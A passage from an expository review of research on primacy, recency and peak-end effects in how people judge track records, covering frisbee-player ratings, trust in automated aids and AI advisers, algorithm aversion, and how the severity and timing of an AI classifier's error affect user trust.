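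The table shows the average of the final ratings for overall ability, disc control and speed of thought, on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column subtracts each observer's rating of the control player, because some people rate more generously than others. Positive differences indicate primacy.

| Group | Worsening record | Improving record | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
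| One final judgement | 5.89 | 4.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| One brief rating after each clip | 5.50 | 4.94 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Full ratings after each clip | 4.81 | 5.17 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| One final judgement, with gaps | 5.66 | 4.67 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The adjusted differences were significant in every group except the one that gave full ratings after each clip, so full ratings removed the primacy effect. The pauses can't explain this, because observers who had the pauses without the ratings still showed primacy. But full ratings after each clip did not produce the recency effect that the model predicts. Ratings of the player's athleticism and attitude showed no significant order effect in any group, so early success did not make the player seem better in every way.

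The experiment gives good reason to think that primacy persists when observers make brief running ratings, but little reason to think that such ratings strengthen it. The adjusted difference for this group is the largest in the table, but the unadjusted difference is only 0.56. The rest of the adjusted difference arises because observers in the group who saw the worsening record happened to rate the control player about half a point lower than those who saw the improving one. Smith also collected the data for this group about a year after the data for the others.

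There were only 30 people for each order in each group, and Smith's *t*-values imply a margin of error of about two-thirds of a point on each adjusted difference. The near-zero result is therefore consistent with a modest recency effect, and the drop from 0.76 to 0.01 could be partly chance. But Smith repeated the comparison with 160 players and the same videos, and again found a primacy effect when observers gave a single final judgement and no significant order effect when they gave ratings after each clip.

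### Why running judgements can still show primacy

Smith explains these results by supposing that observers adjust their opinions by different amounts. Score the good clips as 8, the moderate ones as 5 and the poor ones as 2. The observer takes the first clip as the anchor and then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new clip:

| Fraction moved after each clip | Worsening record | Improving record | Result |
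|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.47 | 7.53 | Strong recency |
| 0.16 | 5.03 | 4.97 | Almost no order effect |
| 0.10 | 5.96 | 4.04 | Primacy |

If the fraction is large, later clips soon outweigh the first impression. If it is small, the first clip keeps most of its influence, because the observer fully adopted the impression it gave and then barely changed it. On this explanation, a single brief rating led to small adjustments and a full set of ratings to somewhat larger ones.

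At a fraction of 0.16, the first clip has about 30% of the total weight, the second 6% and the last 16%. The primacy and recency effects happen to cancel out, so the absence of an order effect in the full-ratings group doesn't show that these observers weighted the clips equally.

The explanation is plausible, but Smith chose the fractions after seeing the results. Since the model can produce primacy, recency or neither from running judgements, depending on the fraction, the final ratings alone can't confirm the explanation. The ratings after each clip could, because they show how much observers changed their ratings each time. If Smith is right, observers who gave brief ratings should have changed them less than those who gave full ratings. Full ratings also made observers think about disc control and speed of thought separately, which might have mattered more than the size of the adjustments.

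Small average adjustments can also come from people who often don't adjust at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines repeated reports of how likely an AI is to be correct and finds that many don't change from one encounter to the next. It builds on a model by Henckel and colleagues that separates whether people change a stated belief from how far they change it. Suppose observers move their rating halfway towards one clip in five, at random, and otherwise repeat the previous rating. Averaged over many observers, the ratings would be the same as if everyone had moved a tenth of the way each time, and would show primacy. People asked for a rating after every outcome may therefore not reconsider it each time.

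Researchers can check this by comparing each change with the change the evidence justifies. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) does this for people working with an AI, with the beta formula as the standard. Adjustments that shrink more slowly than the formula requires would suggest recency, and adjustments that shrink faster would suggest primacy.

### Delays and long records

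The 12-second gaps in the frisbee experiment did not weaken primacy, but longer breaks may. In Luchins's experiments, people read one passage describing introverted behaviour and another describing extraverted behaviour. A five-minute delay between the passages moved judgements towards recency, and a 17-minute delay moved them further. People may see a record with several short gaps as one performance, but see it as two if there is a single long break. A long break also gives them more time to forget the early outcomes.

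Smith later put one break halfway through the frisbee clips and asked for a final judgement. With no break, observers rated the player with the worsening record higher for overall ability than the one with the improving record, by 5.76 to 4.88. When there was a break but no task to do in it, the ratings were almost equal, at 5.76 and 5.72. When observers spent the break planning a team's defence, they rated the player with the improving record higher, by 6.20 to 4.96. The passing of time alone therefore seems to have removed primacy, while occupying observers' minds produced recency.

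Rottman and Zhang's drug study extends the comparison to much longer delays, with episodes either about 15 seconds or a day apart. Its 24 items count as a long sequence under Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, so their model predicts a shift towards primacy. Neither version of the study showed this shift. The 24-day version produced recency, and in the single-sitting version the evidence for no order effect was about 2.5 to 6 times as strong as the evidence for one, depending on the measure.

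The difference between the two versions was not significant in the full data. When Rottman and Zhang used only the first version each person completed, it was significant for three of the five measures: predictions about the next day, whether to keep taking the drug, and the drug's average effect. These analyses avoid any influence of one version on the other, but they use half the data.

Participants also had to predict in every episode whether the side effect would occur. This may have encouraged them to update their judgement of the drug's overall strength as they went, even though they didn't have to report that judgement each time. That could explain why there was no primacy in the single sitting. People made the predictions in both versions, so the predictions can't explain a difference between the two.

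The study also suggests that people keep more information than the belief-adjustment model allows. In that model, an observer keeps only a current opinion, and so could say how strong the drug seemed now but not whether it had been stronger at the start. Participants could tell the early episodes from the late ones in both versions, though less clearly over 24 days. Rottman and Zhang raise the same objection to simple reinforcement-learning models, in which each new event updates a single estimate.

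People apparently did this by keeping a general sense of how the drug had worked at first, separate from both their current opinion and their memory of particular days. They do not seem to have relied on individual episodes, because the ones they could recall implied too small a difference in the drug's effect between the two halves. In the single sitting the implied difference was 0.17, when the true difference was 0.67, and over 24 days it was 0.04, which could not be distinguished from zero. Someone judging an employee might similarly know that the first months went badly without remembering a single mistake, and could use that knowledge if asked about the whole year.

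### Loose terms and hidden updating

The model's predictions depend on whether the evidence is short or long and simple or complex, but these terms are hard to apply. Smith notes that the division between short and long sequences was based on the lengths used in existing experiments, not on theory. Hogarth and Einhorn also did not define an item, which could be a word, a number or a sentence. The football clips count as 8 items or 24, depending on whether receiving the ball, turning and passing are one action or three.

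Complexity is even more subjective. Hogarth and Einhorn classified the descriptions used by Dreben and colleagues as simple partly because participants had only ten seconds to read and rate each one. Highhouse and Gallo found recency in both final and running judgements of a job candidate's two role-play exercises, and concluded that the exercises must have been complex. Their conclusion is reasonable, but if researchers decide what is complex after seeing the result, recency can never be evidence against the model.

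The same uncertainty affects the experiments on track records. Jones and colleagues used thirty problems, a long and simple sequence, which fits the primacy they found. Jones and Welsh found recency with a strategy game, which fits if the game was complex, but it also fits their own explanation that observers thought the player was learning. Luebbers and colleagues collected a rating of each of six robot videos, but no running rating of the robot as a whole. The recency they found in the final judgements is expected if the videos were complex, but simple videos should have produced primacy.

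Independent evidence suggests that mental effort affects whether people show primacy or recency, but the findings differ. Rottman and Zhang cite experiments in which extra demands on working memory led to more recency in causal judgements. This supports the idea that people update along the way when they can't hold all the evidence in mind. But Webster, Richter and Kruglanski found that students who had just sat an exam showed more primacy in judging a job applicant than students who were not tired. Hogarth and Einhorn's model is consistent with both results if demanding evidence makes people update more often and tiredness makes them update less. However, it does not predict which will happen when a tired person judges complex evidence, as is common when marking a pile of exams.

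The most serious problem is that a final judgement doesn't show whether the person updated their opinion after each outcome or waited until the end. Hogarth and Einhorn explained the 15 experiments in which final judgements showed recency mainly by saying that people had probably updated as they went. Without separate evidence of this, primacy can be taken as support for the model and recency as a sign of updating, so neither result can count against it. Researchers could test for updating by stopping some observers partway through, without warning, and asking for their opinion. Those who had been updating should answer faster than those who had been waiting, who would still have to work it out.

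Running judgements test the model more fairly, because people have to respond to every outcome. In this format, studies of adjectives, trials and audits strongly support the model, but studies of ability do not. Greenlees and colleagues found primacy, and Smith found either primacy or no order effect, depending on how much observers had to rate. Smith suggests that people see ability as stable and so give unusual weight to the first impression. If so, an anchor formed from a player's first few attempts may be harder to shift than one formed from the first witness in a trial, and frequent ratings may help counter primacy without causing recency.

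## Improving and worsening records with the same total

If observers favour early successes because they see ability as stable, as Smith suggests, then believing that the agent is learning should give them a reason to weight the last tasks more heavily than the first. They might then think more highly of a student who went from failing to succeeding than of one who did the reverse. Researchers have tested this idea by varying the task, the observers' beliefs and the observers' role in what happens.

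### Tasks that leave room for learning

In 1971, Jones and Welsh argued that primacy was a limited effect and that recency was the rule in everyday life. They thought the separate questions in the 1968 experiments left little room for learning. In a strategy game, by contrast, a player has to adapt and can use what happened earlier.

As Smith describes their experiment, observers watched two students play such a game. One student fell steadily behind in the first third, neither gained nor lost in the middle, and caught up in the final third, so the game ended in a tie. The other student's record was the reverse. Observers judged the student who caught up to be more retentive, more successful and generally smarter.

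The two students finished with the same total, so it was a mistake to call one more successful. The other two judgements are easier to defend if the student who caught up did so by working out how to play. But one student's gains were the other's losses, so anything that made the late recovery impressive also made the late collapse look bad. If both students were learning, each was harder to beat at the end than at the start, which would make late gains worth more than early ones.

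In a 1975 experiment without an opponent, 115 observers each saw a graph of a student's supposed results on a series of concept-formation exercises, in which the learner works out what a set of examples has in common. The student succeeded in both halves, failed in both, went from success to failure, or went from failure to success. The second half affected how able the student seemed far more than the first. Allen and Feldman had earlier used the same four patterns with tutors who watched a student answer mathematics questions, but in their study the first half mattered more.

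The contrast supports Jones and Welsh. Someone who has grasped a concept should keep getting the exercises right, so a late run of successes suggests that the student now understands. But a graph also shows the whole record at once, so observers don't have to remember the beginning or stay alert until the end, and they can hardly miss a change halfway. Fading attention, one of the main explanations of primacy, therefore can't affect their judgments. Observers who watched the same exercises one at a time might have shown less recency.

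In *Pattern of past performance and expected future performance*, Cooper, Lowe and Baron (1976) reported a reversal of the primacy effect when people judged how someone would perform in future. This makes sense if the person may have changed. However, asking for a prediction is not enough to produce recency, since observers in the 1968 experiments and in McAndrew's expected more from the person who had started well.

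### Beliefs about whether ability can grow

Observers can also disagree about whether learning is possible on the same task. In *Making judgments about ability*, Butler tested whether these beliefs determine the direction of the order effect. Participants saw a pupil's mathematics scores, which either rose or fell, and rated their agreement with statements, for example that people can't do much to change their mathematical ability.

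People who thought ability was fixed favoured the pupil with falling scores, while those who thought it could grow favoured the pupil with rising scores and treated the last result, not the first, as the most informative. In a second study, people judged their own ability in the same way.

People who hold different beliefs about ability may differ in other ways, such as how well they did at school, so Butler also induced one belief or the other experimentally and found similar effects. This is the best evidence that the beliefs themselves influence the judgement. When judging themselves, people who thought ability could grow also paid more attention to how their own results had changed, while those who thought it was fixed paid more attention to how they compared with others.

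Someone who believes that ability is fixed still needs a further reason to give early results more weight. If they think of ability as talent, they may suspect that later results also reflect practice. They would then see a pupil's first attempt at a new kind of problem as the best test of talent, and later successes as showing only that the pupil has had time to prepare. Late failures are harder to dismiss because practice should have made them less likely, so the observer would have to attribute them to something like boredom.

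A related experiment by Erdley and Dweck (1993), which Smith reviews, concerned character instead of ability. Children aged 9 to 11 watched slides of another child behaving badly. Half then saw more bad behaviour and half saw good behaviour. Children who thought personality was fixed rated the child about the same either way, while those who thought it could change gave better ratings after the good behaviour. No group saw the good behaviour first, so the experiment measures willingness to revise a bad impression, not an order effect.

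Smith looked for Butler's pattern in the second frisbee experiment, which had 160 players, using three statements adapted from Butler's. Smith classed players whose agreement averaged at least 4 out of 6 as believing that ability is fixed, and those who averaged 3 or less as believing that it can grow. Both groups showed a primacy effect in their final judgements, and its size did not differ significantly between them. The order effect in ratings after each clip did not differ significantly between the groups either.

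This is weak evidence against Butler's explanation. Smith's statistics imply that only about 67 players with a clear belief gave final judgements, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Players also answered the questions about ability after watching the clips, and the clips may have influenced their answers. Most importantly, someone can believe that players improve over months of training without believing that this player improved between the first throw and the eighth, since a few throws leave less time for learning than a series of school marks.

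### Helping a person or raising a score

An observer's own goals can also reverse the effect. In *Inferring abilities after influencing performance* (Aronson and Jones, 1992), people gave clues to someone solving anagrams. Half of these helpers tried to raise the person's score, and the other half tried to make the person better at solving anagrams. The total number of successes was the same, but they came either mostly early or mostly late. Helpers trying to raise the score thought the person with the worsening record was more intelligent, while those trying to improve the person's ability thought the person with the improving record was.

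Aronson and Jones suggest that helpers who cared about the score focused on whether each clue led to an answer, while those who cared about ability looked for a gradual effect of all their clues. The result might also reflect vanity. A helper who sees a pupil improve can take this as proof of good teaching, and may think better of the pupil for responding to it.

In a second experiment, people received the same instructions and saw the same results, but only watched someone else give the clues. All of them thought the solver with the worsening record was more intelligent, whichever goal the helper had. Knowing that the helper was trying to teach the solver was therefore not enough to make observers favour improvement. People may favour it only when they are responsible for the teaching or are looking for signs that it has worked.

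### What would refute the learning explanation

Together, these experiments suggest the hypothesis that observers give late outcomes more weight when they believe the agent could have changed during the record and are looking for such a change, and that otherwise they settle on an estimate of the agent's reliability early and stick to it.

A good way to test the hypothesis would be to tell half of the observers that the agent can learn during the tasks and the other half that it can't, then show everyone the same records. If both halves believed what they were told and still showed the same order effect, the hypothesis would be wrong. The people who watched the anagram lessons may already be a counterexample. If they thought the lessons could work, then under the hypothesis they should have favoured the improving record. But if they doubted that anyone could get better at anagrams in one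 session, their judgements fit the hypothesis.

The hypothesis also does not fully explain recency. Some people overreacted to the last card from a deck that they knew could not change, so recency does not require a belief in learning.

People who think that pupils can learn to do fractions will rarely think that pupils can lose the skill in an afternoon, so belief in growth should raise the rating of the improving record but leave the rating of the worsening one roughly unchanged. Testing this would also require a baseline record with the successes spread evenly. The prediction is different for machines, because people know that machines can break down as well as be improved.

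### An automated aid that got better or worse

Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab ran an online experiment with an automated aid whose reliability changed. The 98 participants played geologists testing soil by colour. On each of 300 trials, the aid recommended "blue" or "orange", a picture of blue and orange squares appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant chose the colour that covered more of it. The colours were split 51 to 49, which made the task hard without help.

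For 53 people, the aid was right in 50% of the first 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points in each later block of 50, ending at 100%. For the other 45, it started at 100% and fell to 50% in the same steps. Both aids were right 75% of the time overall. After every ten trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they could trust the aid. Each block was a new location, and the instructions warned participants that the aid's accuracy might vary between locations.

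Trust in the worsening aid started high, rose slightly during the first block and later declined, as it should have. Trust in the improving aid also declined, and was still declining at the end, when the aid was always right. Averaged over the whole session, trust in the two aids did not differ significantly.

An observer who knew every outcome and counted them equally would have estimated both aids' reliability at about 75% by the end. With a discounting factor of 0.9 for older outcomes, the observer would have estimated about 92% for the improving aid and near 50% for the worsening one. Neither method would make trust fall steadily as the aid improved. The warning about locations gave participants a further reason not to trust the aid less in the last block because of its errors in the first.

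Participants' behavior was more sensible than what they said. Their accuracy rose over the session with the improving aid and fell with the worsening one. Practice can't explain both changes, so participants probably followed the aid at least some of the time. The researchers couldn't measure reliance directly, because participants saw the recommendation before they had formed their own opinion. Someone who answered "blue" after the aid recommended "blue" might have followed the aid or simply seen more blue.

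In a second experiment, another 49 people used an aid that started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose for the first four blocks and then levelled off. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab suggests that people who start with a very unreliable aid learn to ignore it and then stop checking whether it has improved.

This explanation is plausible, but the second experiment doesn't test it cleanly. The aid that started at 70% was right 90% of the time overall, compared with 75% for the other, so its users had more reason to trust it. The researchers also recruited these users separately. Oddly, they trusted their aid less in the first block than the earlier participants had trusted the aid that was right only half the time. A low opinion at the start therefore doesn't prevent trust from growing. If the start matters, it is more likely because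 people stop paying attention to an aid that doesn't help them.

### Improvement that users can't see

Participants in both experiments received no feedback. They could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with what they saw, and agreement can be a poor guide to reliability. Suppose a user would be right with probability *p* alone, the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

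*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

| User's accuracy alone | Agreement if the aid is right 50% of the time | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 80% |

A user who is right 60% of the time without the aid would see agreement rise by only ten points as the aid went from useless to perfect, and even the perfect aid would seem wrong on four trials out of ten. A user who was guessing would see no change in agreement. This may help explain why the aid's reliability affected trust more when participants felt more confident in their own ability. It doesn't explain why trust in the improving aid kept falling, since agreement should have risen at least slightly.

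Research on conversational AI also shows how much feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently helpful model 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

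When the researchers tested the questions on other students, the average accuracy was 47%. At that level, people can learn almost nothing about an adviser's accuracy by comparing its answers with their own. The models' accuracy did not rise or fall over time, so the experiments did not directly test the effect of order. But if people without feedback can't tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice an adviser gradually changing from one to the other.

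### Software that visibly learns

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) showed people an improving adviser and told them the right answer each time. The 452 participants played a call-centre manager and forecast how many calls would come in on a given day. They made eight practice forecasts, then a ninth whose accuracy affected their pay. The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and both gave the same estimates.

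The improving adviser's error fell every round, from 12.0% in the first practice round to 4.5% in the eighth. The steady adviser's error varied with no trend and was also 4.5% in the eighth. Over all eight rounds, the steady adviser was more accurate, with an average error of 5.5%, compared with 6.3% for the improving adviser. Two other groups practised without an adviser and received advice only on the ninth forecast.

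For that forecast, participants gave an estimate, saw the adviser's, and could then revise their own. Berger and colleagues measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 5,000 calls, receives advice of 6,000 and moves to 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%. The table shows the average weight in each group.

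| Adviser | Not seen before | Steady record | Improving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry Expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Prediction Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People relied significantly more on the improving software than on the steady software, although the steady one had been more accurate overall. Improvement did not increase reliance on the human expert. The size of these effects is uncertain, because the differences between human and software advisers had standard errors of 11 to 13 percentage points.

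Berger and colleagues matched the advisers' accuracy in the eighth round so that a better last estimate couldn't explain the result, but a more gradual recency effect still could. The improving adviser's error was below 5% in each of the last three rounds, so anyone who gave recent rounds more weight could have thought it was more accurate without believing that it was learning. However, they should then have favoured the improving human too, whose estimates were identical to the software's. Participants seem to have treated the trend as informative about the software in particular.

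They may have done so because they expected a human to learn but not a computer program. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies in which people tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their mistakes. Emphasising that an algorithm could learn made people more willing to use it. If people assume that software can't learn, they will think it is likely to repeat an error, and seeing it improve corrects that belief.

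People may respond to being told that an agent learns, even if they don't see it improve. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants made financial or health decisions. They used algorithms more when these were labelled as learning. Once the accuracy of the advice had improved beyond a certain point, use of the labelled algorithms also increased more than use of the unlabelled ones. The label thus seems to change how people respond to an agent's record, much as inducing a belief about ability did in Butler's study. It could also mislead people if the algorithm has stopped improving.

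None of these results shows that people prefer an improving machine to a worsening one with the same total, because Berger and colleagues did not include a worsening adviser. Such an adviser's last estimate would have been 12.0% out, and participants would probably have relied on it very little. The soil-testing experiment compared mirror-image records, but without feedback. An experiment that combined the two designs would be much more informative than either.

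### Less evidence for decline than for improvement

People may find evidence of decline more convincing than evidence of improvement. Jacobs's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out* describes ten studies, published in 2017, in which Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein of the University of Chicago reported this asymmetry. In one study, 239 people read eight scenarios about gradual change. In the sports scenario, some said how many poor performances, from one to ten, would convince them that a good athlete was in lasting decline. Others said how many good performances would convince them that a poor athlete was really improving. In all eight scenarios, people needed less evidence to conclude that there was a decline.

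O'Brien and Klein found the same asymmetry in judgements of character. In an experiment described in Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*, people read about an office worker who sometimes held doors open for her colleagues and sometimes spread gossip. They decided she had changed for the worse after a few weeks of bad behaviour, but she had to behave well for much longer before they decided she had changed for the better.

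This could produce a lopsided order effect. If an observer is convinced that the agent with eight successes in its first ten tasks and two in its last ten has declined, they will judge it on the last ten alone, and the beta formula gives 0.25. For the reverse record, the same observer may not yet believe that the agent has improved and will count all twenty tasks, which gives 0.50. The improving record gets the higher rating only because the worsening one is rated below its overall success rate. The robot ratings that Luebbers and colleagues collected showed this pattern.

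It can be reasonable to need less evidence for decline than for improvement. By the earlier calculation, either record is about 16 times as probable with a change halfway as without one. Suppose an observer thinks a machine has a 5% chance of deteriorating during the twenty tasks but only a 1% chance of improving without repair. The observer should then be about 45% sure of a change after the worsening record, as before, but only about 14% sure after the improving one. The estimated chance of success on the next task is 0.39 after the worsening record and 0.53 after the improving one. For a student at the start of a course, the starting probabilities should be reversed.

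Another of O'Brien and Klein's studies is harder to explain this way. They showed 500 people an ambiguous graph that supposedly traced the US economy from the 1950s to the 2000s. They told half that it showed gradual improvement and the other half that it showed decline. People were more likely to see a real trend rather than noise when they thought the graph showed decline. Since the American economy grew enormously over those decades, background knowledge should have made improvement more believable. However, an economy is not an agent with a track record, and participants may have been thinking of something other than growth, such as job security.

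### Liking improvement and expecting more of it

An observer may favour an improving agent because they think it is now more reliable than its total suggests, or because they expect it to get better still. They may also admire improvement, perhaps because it shows effort, without believing that the agent is or will become more reliable.

Soliman and Buehler (2018) compared candidates who were good throughout with candidates who started lower and reached the same level. According to *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025), people thought the improving candidates had tried harder and deserved more, even when the steady ones had performed better overall. They favoured improving candidates for jobs and promotions, where future performance matters, but steady ones for scholarships and rewards, which recognise past achievement.

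People preferred improving candidates when hiring but not when awarding scholarships, so their preference looks more like an expectation about the future than a general liking for improvement. It's less clear whether they expected further improvement or just thought that someone who tries hard makes a better employee.

Milczarski and colleagues found the opposite preference in their first experiment, although it was also about hiring. They asked 208 people whether a friend who owned a tattoo studio should take on an artist or buy a tattooing machine, and showed them one early and one recent tattoo. The recent tattoo was always good, but the early one was either just as good or clearly worse. People recommended improving candidates less strongly than consistently good ones, by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and whether the candidate was human made no significant difference. Because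 tattoos are permanent, customers may care more about avoiding a bad one than about future progress, and two good tattoos are better evidence of consistency than one.

In a second experiment, another 195 people saw graphs of performance in sales, law, logistics and tattooing. They preferred humans to AI when performance was steady, but not when it was improving. As in the call-centre experiment, improvement seems to have removed software's disadvantage.

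Expecting further improvement can't easily justify how much people relied on the improving software in that call-centre experiment. Its error had almost stopped falling, from 4.8% to 4.6% to 4.5% in the last three rounds, so if the trend had continued, the ninth estimate would have been only slightly better than the eighth. Yet people weighted its advice 24 percentage points more than the steady software's. They may have extrapolated from the large early gains, given recent rounds more weight, or become more forgiving after seeing that the software could correct itself.

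Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants, after the last practice round, that the software would stop learning and would stay at its current level. Participants who had relied on it because they expected further improvement should then rely on it less, while those who were judging by its recent accuracy would have no reason to change. To find out whether people simply admire improvement, researchers could ask them to divide a prize between two agents with the same total, one improving and one worsening, neither of which would perform the task again.

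## The peak-end rule applied to track records

An improving record also ends well, so people who prefer it may simply like the ending. The peak-end rule is a more specific version of this idea. In its simplest form, people's judgement of a sequence is the average of its most extreme moment, the *peak*, and its last moment:

*J* = (peak + end) / 2.

A related claim, *duration neglect*, is that the length of the sequence barely affects the judgement.

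### Remembered pain and pleasure

Psychologists first tested the rule on feelings. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people film clips that ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one three times as long. A weighted average of people's most intense and final ratings during a clip predicted their overall rating well, and adding the clip's length did not improve the prediction.

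Redelmeier and Kahneman then studied patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, who reported their discomfort every minute. The procedures lasted 4 to 69 minutes. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that the worst and last ratings together predicted how bad the procedure seemed to patients immediately afterwards and a month later, while its length had no significant effect. The doctors and nurses never saw these ratings, but their own estimates of each patient's discomfort followed the same pattern.

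In their own experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students complete two trials. In one trial, the students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. Some students did the longer trial first. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

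The worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, so this experiment provides evidence about endings but little about peaks. An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman tested both. It comes closer to judging a track record because participants judged someone else's experience from a list of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes. The peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in participants' judgements. People thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort. The rule gives 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one. A plain average would also favour the longer series, but only slightly, at 4.75 against 5.

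A meta-analysis supports the rule for experiences in general. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluation of it. The first moment, the trend and the amount of variation were weaker predictors, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Experiences with a bad peak and a bad end usually have a bad average too, so a high correlation doesn't show which of these people used. To find out, researchers have to hold the average constant while they change the peak or the end.

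### Why successes and failures may have no peak

If each success scores 1 and each failure 0, a track record has no single most extreme moment, because every failure is equally bad. When the peak is defined as the worst moment, the rule gives 0 to any record that ends in failure and 0.5 to any record that contains a failure but ends in success. An agent that succeeded nineteen times and then failed once would get the same rating as one that failed twenty times. Nobody has suggested that people judge this crudely, and for such records the rule is little more than an extreme form of recency.

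A track record has a peak only if its failures differ in severity. For example, a navigation system makes a worse mistake by sending a driver into a river than by sending them down the wrong side street. Even then, it isn't obvious which moment is the peak, because performance can be extremely good or extremely bad, whereas discomfort only ranges from none to unbearable. A researcher who chooses the best or worst moment as the peak after seeing the ratings can make the rule fit a wide range of results.

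The standard for a good judgement is different too. Nobody can look up how unpleasant a colonoscopy was overall, although Kahneman and colleagues did consider it a mistake to choose the longer cold-water trial. But how often a source was right can be counted. A grave error counts as one error, just like a trivial one, so an observer who thinks a source was right less often because one of its errors was grave is mistaken.

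Whether to rely on a source depends partly on how serious its errors are. Suppose two sources are each wrong once in twenty tasks, but one source's errors cost €10 and the other's cost €1,000. The expected cost per task is €0.50 for the first and €50 for the second, so the second deserves less trust. This justifies giving a serious error extra weight wherever it came in the record, but not extra weight for coming last.

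Duration neglect would be a more serious error in judging reliability than in remembering pain. With the beta formula, ten successes followed by one failure give an estimate of 11/13, or 0.85, and a hundred successes followed by one failure give 101/103, or 0.98. The two records have the same worst and last moments, so an observer who followed the peak-end rule would rate the two agents equally.

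### Separating the peak from the end

When the worst failure comes last, it is both the peak and the end, so we can't tell from a low rating which of them mattered. A better design keeps the last outcome the same and changes the worst failure, by making it graver, moving it or repeating it. The table shows how three observers would rate records of six tasks. A task without an error is a success and scores 10, a mild error scores 6 and a grave error scores 0. The recency observer gives each outcome 0.8 times the weight of the one after it, and the peak-end observer averages the worst outcome and the last.

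| Errors in the record | Equal weights | Recency | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild error on the second task | 9.33 | 9.56 | 8 |
| Grave error on the second task | 8.33 | 8.89 | 5 |
| Grave error on the fifth task | 8.33 | 7.83 | 5 |
| Grave errors on the second and fifth tasks | 6.67 | 6.72 | 5 |
| Grave error on the last task | 8.33 | 7.29 | 0 |

Moving a grave error from the second task to the fifth lowers the recency observer's rating but not the peak-end observer's. Adding a second grave error lowers every observer's rating except the peak-end observer's, which already reflects the worst moment. This second prediction is the rule's most distinctive, because someone judging reliability would normally care whether a serious failure happened once or twice.

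In the robot experiment, Luebbers and colleagues changed when the failures occurred but not their number or severity, so their results can't distinguish the peak-end rule from extra weight on the last outcome alone.

### One misclassification in fourteen

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the rule for judgments of reliability in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified. Some participants imagined they were military operators looking for threats, and others imagined they were moderators protecting teenagers on social media. After each image, participants said whether they agreed with the AI and then learned the correct answer.

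The AI either made no errors or raised one false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm was either severe or mild, as 117 other people had judged beforehand, and it came first, last or at a random point in between. Participants then answered 12 questions about trust. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of error | First | In between | Last | No error |
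|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Over both types of error, average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, a very small difference. The combination of severity and timing mattered more. Trust was lowest after a severe error at the end, at 2.72, compared with 3.30 after a mild one. (Freel and colleagues also give the second figure as 3.35, but only 3.30 is consistent with the overall average of 3.01.)

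These averages fit the peak-end rule surprisingly well. Mild errors did no visible damage, so they can be treated like correct answers. Compared with a mild error in the same position, a severe one lowered trust by 0.26 when it came first, 0.22 when it came in between and 0.58 when it came last. If the peak and the end count equally, a severe error at the end should do twice as much damage as an earlier one, because it is both the peak and the end. It did a little more than twice as much. However, an observer who averaged all 14 outcomes but gave the last one double weight would produce the same pattern. Because each record contained only one error, the experiment can't distinguish between the two rules.

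It is also uncertain whether the timing effect is real. The main analysis gave strong evidence that timing mattered (*p* < .001) and that its effect depended on severity (*p* = .005), but it included the people who saw no error, so it mixed the effect of when an error happens with the effect of whether one happens at all. When Freel and colleagues left those people out, the evidence for timing was much weaker (*p* = .047), and the interaction with severity was no longer significant (*p* = .08).

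The error-free groups also distorted the interaction. The labels "severe" and "mild" did not apply to people who saw no error, yet average trust was 0.14 higher in the group labelled severe. This gap was probably due to chance, but it was in the opposite direction from the gaps in the other columns, so it made the effect of severity look more dependent on timing.

A severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.26 more than the same kind of error at the start. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 45 people, and the margin of error on that difference is about 0.27, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero.

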